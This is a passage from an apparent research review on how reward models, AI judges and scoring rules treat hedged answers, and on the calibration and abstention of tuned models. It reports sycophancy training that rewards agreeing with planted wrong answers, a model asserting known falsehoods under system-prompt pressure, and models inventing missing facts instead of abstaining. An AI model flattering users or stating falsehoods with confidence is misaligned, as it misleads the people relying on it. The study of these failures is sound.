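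| Questions | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly without hedges | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Ranked wrongly without hedges | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the repair, the reward model scored plain wording higher than hedged wording almost regardless of whether it could answer the question. Afterward, it usually scored plain wording higher when it could answer and hedged wording higher when it couldn't. The repair worked less well in some cases, such as Skywork-Qwen-8B, which still scored the plain version higher for 60.8% of the math questions it had ranked wrongly.

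The average loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer fell to roughly zero. Depending on the model and collection, hedged wrong answers now beat plain wrong ones 44% to 83% of the time. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers many other tasks, stayed at 70.1%.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty was expressed in RewardBench 2 replies on which the original and repaired models disagreed. The replies the repaired models preferred expressed significantly more uncertainty than those the original models preferred. This shows that the direction captures hedging in ordinary replies as well as in the short test answers, but it doesn't show that the extra doubt was warranted.

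Projecting out too much can make a reward model worse. In another test, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and measured whether the label a reward model favored tracked its own accuracy. Projecting out the directions for these labels at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences already contained useful information about confidence. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer would therefore need to test the strength on each reward model.

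A deeper problem is that the repaired score depends on which facts the reward model gets right, and the language model may get different ones right. If a language model can reliably name the capital of Mauritania but its reward model can't, the repaired reward may favor "I think it's Nouakchott" over the plain answer. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much language models pick up these biases during RLHF, so it is not yet clear whether the repair improves a trained model's hedging.

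### What an AI judge's guideline says

A developer can write the norm on uncertainty into an AI judge's prompt. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a widely used example, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Some of the models writing the answers received instructions to be honest about what they knew, use words such as "I guess" and "probably" when unsure, and say "I don't know" if necessary.

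*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a newer version of the same process, prints a full honesty template for the judge. The template asks whether the answer's confidence matches its correctness, and tells the judge to treat an answer without any expression of uncertainty as confident. Its scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Answers that receive it |
|---|---|
| 5 | Right and confident, or with mistakes but precise about where the doubt lies |
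| 4 | Right but unconfident, or with subtle mistakes and only general doubt |
| 3 | "I don't know" or a refusal; confident with minor errors; unconfident with significant errors |
| 2 | Confident with major errors, or unconfident and entirely wrong |
| 1 | Confident and entirely wrong |

"I don't know" falls in the middle, below a right answer with a hedge and above an entirely wrong answer of either kind. This agrees with OpenAI's ranking, but the numbers also settle how far apart the outcomes are. For a question with a single short answer, such as a capital city, they produce these average scores:

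| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The plain answer scores best when it is more than 50% likely to be correct, and "I don't know" scores best when it is less likely than that. A general hedge such as "I guess" is never the best choice, even though the original instructions were for answering models to use one when unsure. The judge can also give a longer answer a high score of 5 if it specifies which part is doubtful, so the scale rewards specific doubt much more than vague doubt.

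Honesty is also only one of the four grades. *UltraFeedback* averaged them to train one version of its reward model, so a one-point change in honesty changed the result by a quarter of a point. The helpfulness scale printed in *ActiveUltraFeedback* has no obvious place for "I don't know". Its two lowest scores describe answers with errors, and the next one up requires useful information. A judge still has to choose a helpfulness score, and a low one could cancel the credit for honesty.

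The judge must also determine whether an answer is right, and the template doesn't include a reference answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* told its judge, Qwen3-235B, to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, then averaged the five possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. This produces finer grades with little computation, but the judge can't reason through a doubtful claim before grading it.

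### How AI judges treat hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five AI judges on answers that differed only in how confident they sounded. The researchers had GPT-4o insert common hedges and strengtheners into the answers and checked the results by hand. In one task, the judge was given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. In the other, it picked the correct one of two replies to an instruction.

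The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers in the first task and how often they picked the correct reply in the second. In the last column, only the correct reply is hedged.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Right reply picked, both plain | Right reply picked, right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
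| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favored hedged answers in the first task, but that judge's results for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped in the main table. The figures above match the paper's separate results for its two question sets, where GPT-4-turbo marked down hedged right answers as the other judges did.

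Hedges also led the judges to reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. This doesn't show better judgment, because the model had become more likely to reject any hedged answer, right or wrong.

The inserted phrases included "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a judge could reasonably hesitate to count a reply containing either as an answer. Hedging nevertheless barely affected human judges' accuracy. Nine people, in three groups of three, graded 100 answers with plain, strengthened or hedged wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

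The human test was too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would have been obvious. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that raters slightly prefer plain answers, because the people in this test had the reference answer and judged only correctness. Raters who compare answers usually have no reference and say which answer they like better.

The bias against hedging can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, answers from GPT-4o beat those from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won 22.8% of the time. A developer who used this judge to choose training examples would mostly discard the stronger model's answers because they were hedged.

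When both replies contained a hedge, the judges' accuracy changed little on average. Llama-3-70B picked the right reply 87.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% when both were plain. The problem arises mainly when a judge compares answers with different amounts of hedging, and developers need that comparison to teach a model when to hedge.

The larger Llama model was far less affected than the smaller one, but more capable judges weren't reliably less affected. GPT-4o rejected many more hedged right answers than Llama-3-70B did. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. Not all AI judges show the same tendency. In the VLFeedback dataset described earlier, the answers GPT-4V preferred contained more hedges than those it rejected.

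### Whether instructions correct the bias

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also tested two changes to the prompt for Llama-3-70B. One added a warning that expressions of confidence in the output "may be deceiving", and the other asked the judge to reason step by step before deciding. The table shows how many percentage points the judge's accuracy fell under each prompt when the right answer was hedged.

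| Prompt | Judging one answer | Choosing between two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With the warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The researchers conclude that both methods made judges more robust but did not solve the problem. This holds when judges choose between two replies, where reasoning cut the penalty for hedging by more than half. But when Llama-3-70B judged correct GPT-4 answers one at a time, both methods increased the penalty. With reasoning, it accepted 93.6% of the plain answers and 80.0% of the hedged ones.

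The warning was also a poor test of what a guideline could do, because it included no instruction to ignore hedges when checking an answer against the reference. A judge could take the word "deceiving" as a reason to distrust the hedged answer, which would make the bias worse.

A judge that only checks facts should ignore hedges. But a judge used to train a model to express doubt needs a rule for when a hedge should raise the grade and when it should lower it. Otherwise, the model would get the same reward whether or not it admitted that it was unsure. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) prints a judge's prompt that contains only part of such a rule. According to the prompt, an assistant should express uncertainty explicitly and may say "I don't know", almost the same wording that *UltraFeedback* used for its answering models.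 The judge then chooses which of two responses is better on honesty, a looser task than applying a scale that ranks each combination of correctness and confidence.

The *UltraFeedback* scale provides such a ranking, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* did not rely on it to remove the bias. *ActiveUltraFeedback* dropped the original instruction that had some answering models end with a percentage, such as "Confidence: 80%", because the judge might give artificially low scores to answers that expressed doubt. This was a precaution and does not show how Qwen3-235B grades such answers. It also removes the examples that Leng and colleagues found to be scarce, so a reward model trained on the resulting data would have little chance to learn when a stated 80% deserves a higher score than a stated 100%.

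## How well the confidence of tuned models matches their accuracy

Reward models and AI judges mostly give hedged answers lower scores, so training on those scores should make a model sound more confident than its accuracy justifies. Tests of released models partly confirm this, but the results depend on whether researchers measure a model's internal probabilities, the percentages it states, the wording of its answers or how often it declines to answer.

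### Internal probabilities and stated percentages

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, the fine-tuning and RLHF that turn a text predictor into an assistant. ECE is the average gap between a model's probabilities and its accuracy.

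In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that an RLHF model's probabilities were too extreme, but that dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this. For example, if two options have scores 5 points apart, the division reduces the difference to 2 points and lowers the higher option's probability from 99.3% to 88%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

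Chatbot users don't see these probabilities, but they can ask the model for a percentage. Tian and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). On three sets of factual questions, the percentages were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Asking for a number can therefore recover some of the calibration that RLHF removes, although the multiple-choice results from Terranova and colleagues showed that it doesn't work for every model.

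Comparing a model before and after RLHF can't show which part of the training worsened its calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested one possible cause, a reward for agreeing with the user. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba: the original, one fine-tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning on prompts with wrong answers planted in them. The third version earned 1 point for agreeing with the planted answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording could add as much as half a point, so the best strategy was to endorse the false answer confidently.

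Sahoo then tested all three on 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | 95% interval for the ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.006. If the sycophantic training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance 38% of the time. The experiment didn't produce the "collapse" in the title, which is Sahoo's name for where stronger training might lead. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, because it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began.

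Sahoo also argues that sycophantic training left damage that recalibration couldn't remove. After a correction fitted on separate questions, the sycophantic version had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the trivia version and 0.060 for the original model. But by this measure, the sycophantic version was better calibrated than the original model.

The experiment also could not detect the most likely effect, which was more confident wording. Part of the reward was for such wording, but Sahoo measured only the probabilities of the option letters A to D. The model could have started writing "definitely" much more often without changing those probabilities. The experiment does not compare an untuned model with a tuned one either. Sahoo describes the original model as having only its pretrained weights, but says instruction tuning explains its resistance.

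### Wording in nine models from 2023

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of wording, using nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models available between June and November 2023. They asked each model 284 MMLU questions, each with 49 different prompts, and collected about 125,000 answers. Some prompts asked the model to explain its reasoning, some to express its certainty, and some to do both.

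When the prompt asked for neither, at most 5% of the answers commented on confidence. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a hedge. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

The hedges were justified, since the answers containing them were only slightly more accurate than guesses. Answers containing "I'm certain" were wrong almost as often as they were right, so the strengtheners were not justified, and 17% of all wrong answers contained one.

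The newer test by Sadi and colleagues, described earlier, had similar results. In both tests, a hedge was a fairly good sign that the answer was wrong, but answers without one were not reliably right.

Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners (expressions of certainty) than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, and the smaller Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant used more hedges. In both GPT-3 and Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues found that base models favored hedges and tuned models favored strengtheners. The tuned Llama 2 models had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The result for Llama 2 7B shows that RLHF doesn't always reverse the balance.

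These figures describe what models wrote when a prompt encouraged them to comment on their certainty. One prompt told the model to include "a hedge or a strengthener". Without such encouragement, the main fault was that models stated right and wrong answers alike without saying how certain they were.

### Abstention and reasoning training

Some questions have no good answer, no matter how much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't mentioned.

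The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. These include questions that have false premises, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it avoids a definitive answer, whether by saying "I don't know", answering with caveats or answering only part of the question. Their main measure, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

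Recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, while Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about the same as each other. Small differences between models mean little, because the AI judge that identified abstentions, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

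To see where in training the behavior arises, the researchers tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Better for most kinds of question, but much worse when context is missing |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | Further improvement for most kinds of question |
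| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Points for answers a program can check | Worse |

The middle row shows that preference training tended to help Tülu 3 admit ignorance, which complicates the idea that such training discourages it. The harm came from the last stage, which rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with checkable instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such a clear-cut reward affects how a model handles questions without a clear answer. The reward resembles the incentive to guess that benchmark grading creates. They also suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few questions with missing context, which a developer could fix by adding more.

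Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, get much more of this kind of training. The researchers compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models had trained most and answered more questions correctly.

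The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by cutting ordinary word problems down to their final question. A prompt might contain only "How much does she earn each day?" with no prices or quantities. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention recall stayed about level on one set of word problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

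The models' reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. But a developer can't simply copy these doubts into the answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning too, it also found "abstentions" on questions the model should have answered, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize itself.

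When the researchers added a system prompt describing the situations in which a model should abstain, both kinds of model abstained more often, with no significant increase in needless abstention. The researchers doubt that the prompt gives models the ability to reason about uncertainty, but the result suggests that part of the failure comes from the models' default behavior, which an instruction can change without new training.

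### Current models on questions they may not know

AbstentionBench covers models from 2025 and earlier. For the models of late 2026, the best public figures come from a different benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Every question in it has an answer, but a model may lack the knowledge to give it. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed the benchmark to measure both recall of facts and the ability to abstain when that knowledge is missing.

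The benchmark's main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer isn't penalized, so a model with equally many right and wrong answers scores 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. In the original paper, only three models scored above 0, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

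Scores have since risen a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026. At its highest effort setting, it scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, its predecessor Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and scored 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra.

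If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale implies, the other shares follow:

| Model, highest effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The share of wrong answers halved, but the share of questions the model declined or only partly answered stayed the same. Fable 5.2 therefore improved by answering more questions correctly, not by abstaining more. The two leaderboards may have used different questions. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so if the sets differed, the newer one was harder and the real improvement was larger than the table shows.

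Fable 5.2 still often gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. Fable 5.2's rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Its overall score is at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about a third or more. It gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but its share of right answers is at least 13 percentage points lower.

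A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of a model's quality. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third on this measure with 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a wrong guess lowers it no more than declining to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from June 2026, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on the benchmark but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. In November 2025, Anthropic's models had led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models answered more questions correctly.

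Developers can also shift a model along this trade-off from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If net accuracy is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the additional answers were right. These figures don't suggest that the new model had become better at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

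The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked the model to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. In such cases, the model's internal probability wouldn't help the reader even if it were perfectly calibrated.

More reasoning effort doesn't seem to make Fable 5.2 guess more. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, its accuracy is 77%, 78% and 79% at the three highest effort settings, and its scores imply that about 13%, 13% and 12% of its answers are wrong. This differs from the trend for s1.1, although AbstentionBench uses questions that nobody could answer as written. A model that has learned to recognize gaps in its own knowledge may still fail to notice when a question leaves out necessary information, such as a dog's weight.

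These figures show how often current models answer when they should have declined, but they don't measure calibration in the strict sense. A wrong answer counts the same toward the hallucination rate whether the model wrote "I think" or "I'm certain", and neither the rate nor the main score uses a confidence percentage stated by the model. The figures therefore don't show whether models hedge on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

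### Whether models follow the written norm

Developers and outside researchers have also tested compliance with model specifications directly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 84% and 87%.

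Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what compliance requires. GPT-5 Thinking receives the whole Model Spec and that note, then scores the response five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. People reviewed every prompt and note, and OpenAI checked that the grader's verdicts on invented responses matched human labels.

With nearly 600 prompts, the 17-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far too large to be chance. Part of the difference is unfair to GPT-4o, because OpenAI changed the Spec after training that model. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading, so it could misread a clause in the same way when answering and when grading.

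The test provides very little information about how well models express uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe break the results down by top-level section of the Spec, and each section combines many clauses, so there is no separate score for expressing uncertainty. OpenAI released the suite, so an outsider could rerun the relevant prompts. But the suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and a clause with three prompts can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view". They add that the prompts are simple everyday cases and that the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often a situation arises.

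Even hundreds of prompts on hedging would test compliance rather than calibration. A model passes each prompt by writing one suitable response, so an uncalibrated model could pass by hedging whenever a prompt looked like a test of humility.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) independently audited 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and the rules DeepMind wrote for Sparrow. In the main test, a model from each company answered the prompts for that company's document and then judged its own answers. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

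These figures can't be used to rank the companies' honesty about uncertainty, because the three documents have different requirements and Google's is a set of rules for an older chatbot. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad responses, so the scores don't estimate how the models behave in everyday use. They chart results for each statement in OpenAI's Spec, but with 20 prompts per statement, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

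Most models scored poorly on OpenAI's statement on imminent harm, which asks for a disclaimer and only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could prevent the harm. This finding about how the judges read the text is the most useful one for a norm about hedging.

A model could have raised its score by hedging more and helping less. OpenAI's own example of a compliant response to a gas leak, which says the user "might consider leaving", also hedges at the expense of being helpful. The judges applied the statement correctly as written, so the fault was in the statement itself. If a developer used such scores as a training reward, the model would learn to over-hedge in an emergency while its measured compliance rose.

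### Why models hedge both too much and too little

Complaints that models bury simple answers in caveats and that they state falsehoods with confidence can both be true of the same model. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged some right answers and left most wrong ones unhedged. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant addressed both faults.

One reason is that the complaints concern questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model begins every answer with a hedge that readers take to mean about 70% confidence. That is 25 points too low for easy questions if the model gets 95% of them right, and 30 points too high for hard ones if it gets 40% right. InstructGPT's long answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin was to an easy question. Benchmarks favor hard questions, and Artificial Analysis removes questions once models can answer them easily, so benchmarks will tend to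 reveal overconfidence while users with simple requests notice the caveats.

Many caveats, like the blanket disclaimers described earlier, are also unrelated to the claim beside them. A reply about medication can advise the user to see a doctor and still state the wrong dose without hedging. A reader may object to the disclaimer while a researcher counts the unhedged error, because they are judging different sentences in the same reply.

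Studies may also measure different kinds of confidence, and a result for one kind doesn't show what happened to another. For example, Sahoo found a small change in token probabilities, but the wording could still have changed a lot.

A model's reliability also varies with the subject. By the figures above, Fable 5.2 is right on about 87% of the factual questions it gets either right or wrong. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from a biology exercise with expert teams, that the same underlying model, in its Mythos 5.2 configuration, was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Such judgments have no answer key, so the error would not show up in an accuracy score or a hallucination rate.

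The complaints that models hedge too much and that they hedge too little both stem from models' weak ability to distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Training a model simply to hedge more, or less, reduces one fault but worsens the other. To find out which fault dominates, a developer would have to record each answer's wording, internal probability and correctness, and report the results separately for easy and hard questions.

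## What different scoring rules make a model do, and results of training on them

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks five outcomes, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next. Training requires those numerical differences because a reward is a number. A scoring rule sets them by assigning points based on whether an answer is right and how confidently the model stated it. Two rules can follow OpenAI's ranking exactly and still train a model to behave differently.

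### One ranking, two behaviors

Let a, b, c, d and e be the points for a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. On average, a confident answer earns pa + (1 − p)e, a hedged answer earns pb + (1 − p)d, and no answer earns c. A confident answer therefore beats a hedged one when

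p > (d − e) / ((a − b) + (d − e))

and a hedged answer beats no answer when

p > (c − d) / (b − d)

Here a − b is how much a hedge lowers the score when the answer is right, and d − e is how much it raises the score when the answer is wrong.

Two invented sets of values illustrate how much the distances matter. Rule A gives the five outcomes 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1.5 points, and Rule B gives them 1, 0.5, 0, −0.9 and −1. The table shows average scores. Giving no answer always earns 0.

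| Chance of being right | Rule A, confident | Rule A, hedged | Rule B, confident | Rule B, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.75 | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Under Rule A, a model does best if it abstains when its chance of being right is below about 0.38, hedges up to about 0.83 and answers confidently above that. Under Rule B, it does best if it abstains below 0.5, answers confidently above 0.5 and never hedges. Hedging under Rule B lowers the score for a right answer by half a point and raises the score for a wrong one by only a tenth of a point.

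Hedging is the best choice for some values of p only if (d − e) / (a − b) is greater than (c − d) / (b − c). This means that, for each point lost when the answer is right, switching from a confident answer to a hedged one must save more points when the answer is wrong than switching from a hedged answer to none. The honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback* runs from five to one in equal steps, so the two ratios are equal, which is why a general hedge was never the best choice on that scale.

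Because raters grade by the outcome, even a warranted hedge loses points when the answer is right. If a model is 60% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, hedging all ten under Rule A loses 0.2 points on each right answer but saves a full point on each wrong one, for a net gain of 2.8 points. A rater who sees only one of the right answers sees the 0.2-point loss and not the overall gain.

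Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine how far apart the outcomes' scores should be either. If raters always followed the ranking, the higher outcome would win every comparison, and the usual formula would keep widening the gap between the scores without limit. The gaps in a real reward model come from raters' mistakes and disagreements and from when the developer stops training, so nobody has decided how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one.

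*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, shortens the ranking to a correct answer, then no answer, then a wrong one, and calls it "vague". The paper warns that if scores don't match the real value of answers, an overconfident or underconfident model will outscore one that expresses uncertainty appropriately.

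### Penalties that set a threshold

That article is a revised version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its first half explains why some uncertainty is unavoidable. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but it can't infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many similar facts never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time after pretraining, even if all its training text was true. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but only if the scoring favors that over guessing.

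Most scoring doesn't, because a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p > L / (1 + L). Without a penalty, that threshold is zero. To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence t, a developer sets

L = t / (1 − t)

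A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The 2025 version gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula, and the 2026 version gives 3. Awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, since answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t.

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. The new proposal, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in each question. For example, a question might end with an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model is "behaviorally calibrated" if it answers when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstains when it is below. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds,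 without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt the method, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence if the main tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

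They also tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
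|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (first column), even though it cuts errors. Once the question states the scoring rule, the safeguard helps in every case. Stating the rule also changed the models' behavior without any training. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy when told that wrong guesses carried no penalty, so it had apparently been withholding answers by default.

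However, the models adjusted too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The improvement in the "no penalty, rule stated" column comes from having the model pick the better of its two answers, not from abstaining. The researchers did this because the instructions there ask for a guess.

The experiment shows that a useful safeguard makes a model look worse when it is scored on accuracy. It doesn't show that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason, which is the harder part to prove in the argument that benchmarks make hallucination persist.

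Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess when a user doesn't give one, so a written norm has to set the default. They also note that the right threshold depends on the stakes, because an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. The rule also scores only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "I think it's Nouakchott" gets the same score as "It's Nouakchott", so training on the rule can teach a model when to abstain but not when to hedge.

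### A rule that rewards the true probability

The Brier score covers the whole range of confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and let z be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared error (q − z)², so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score.

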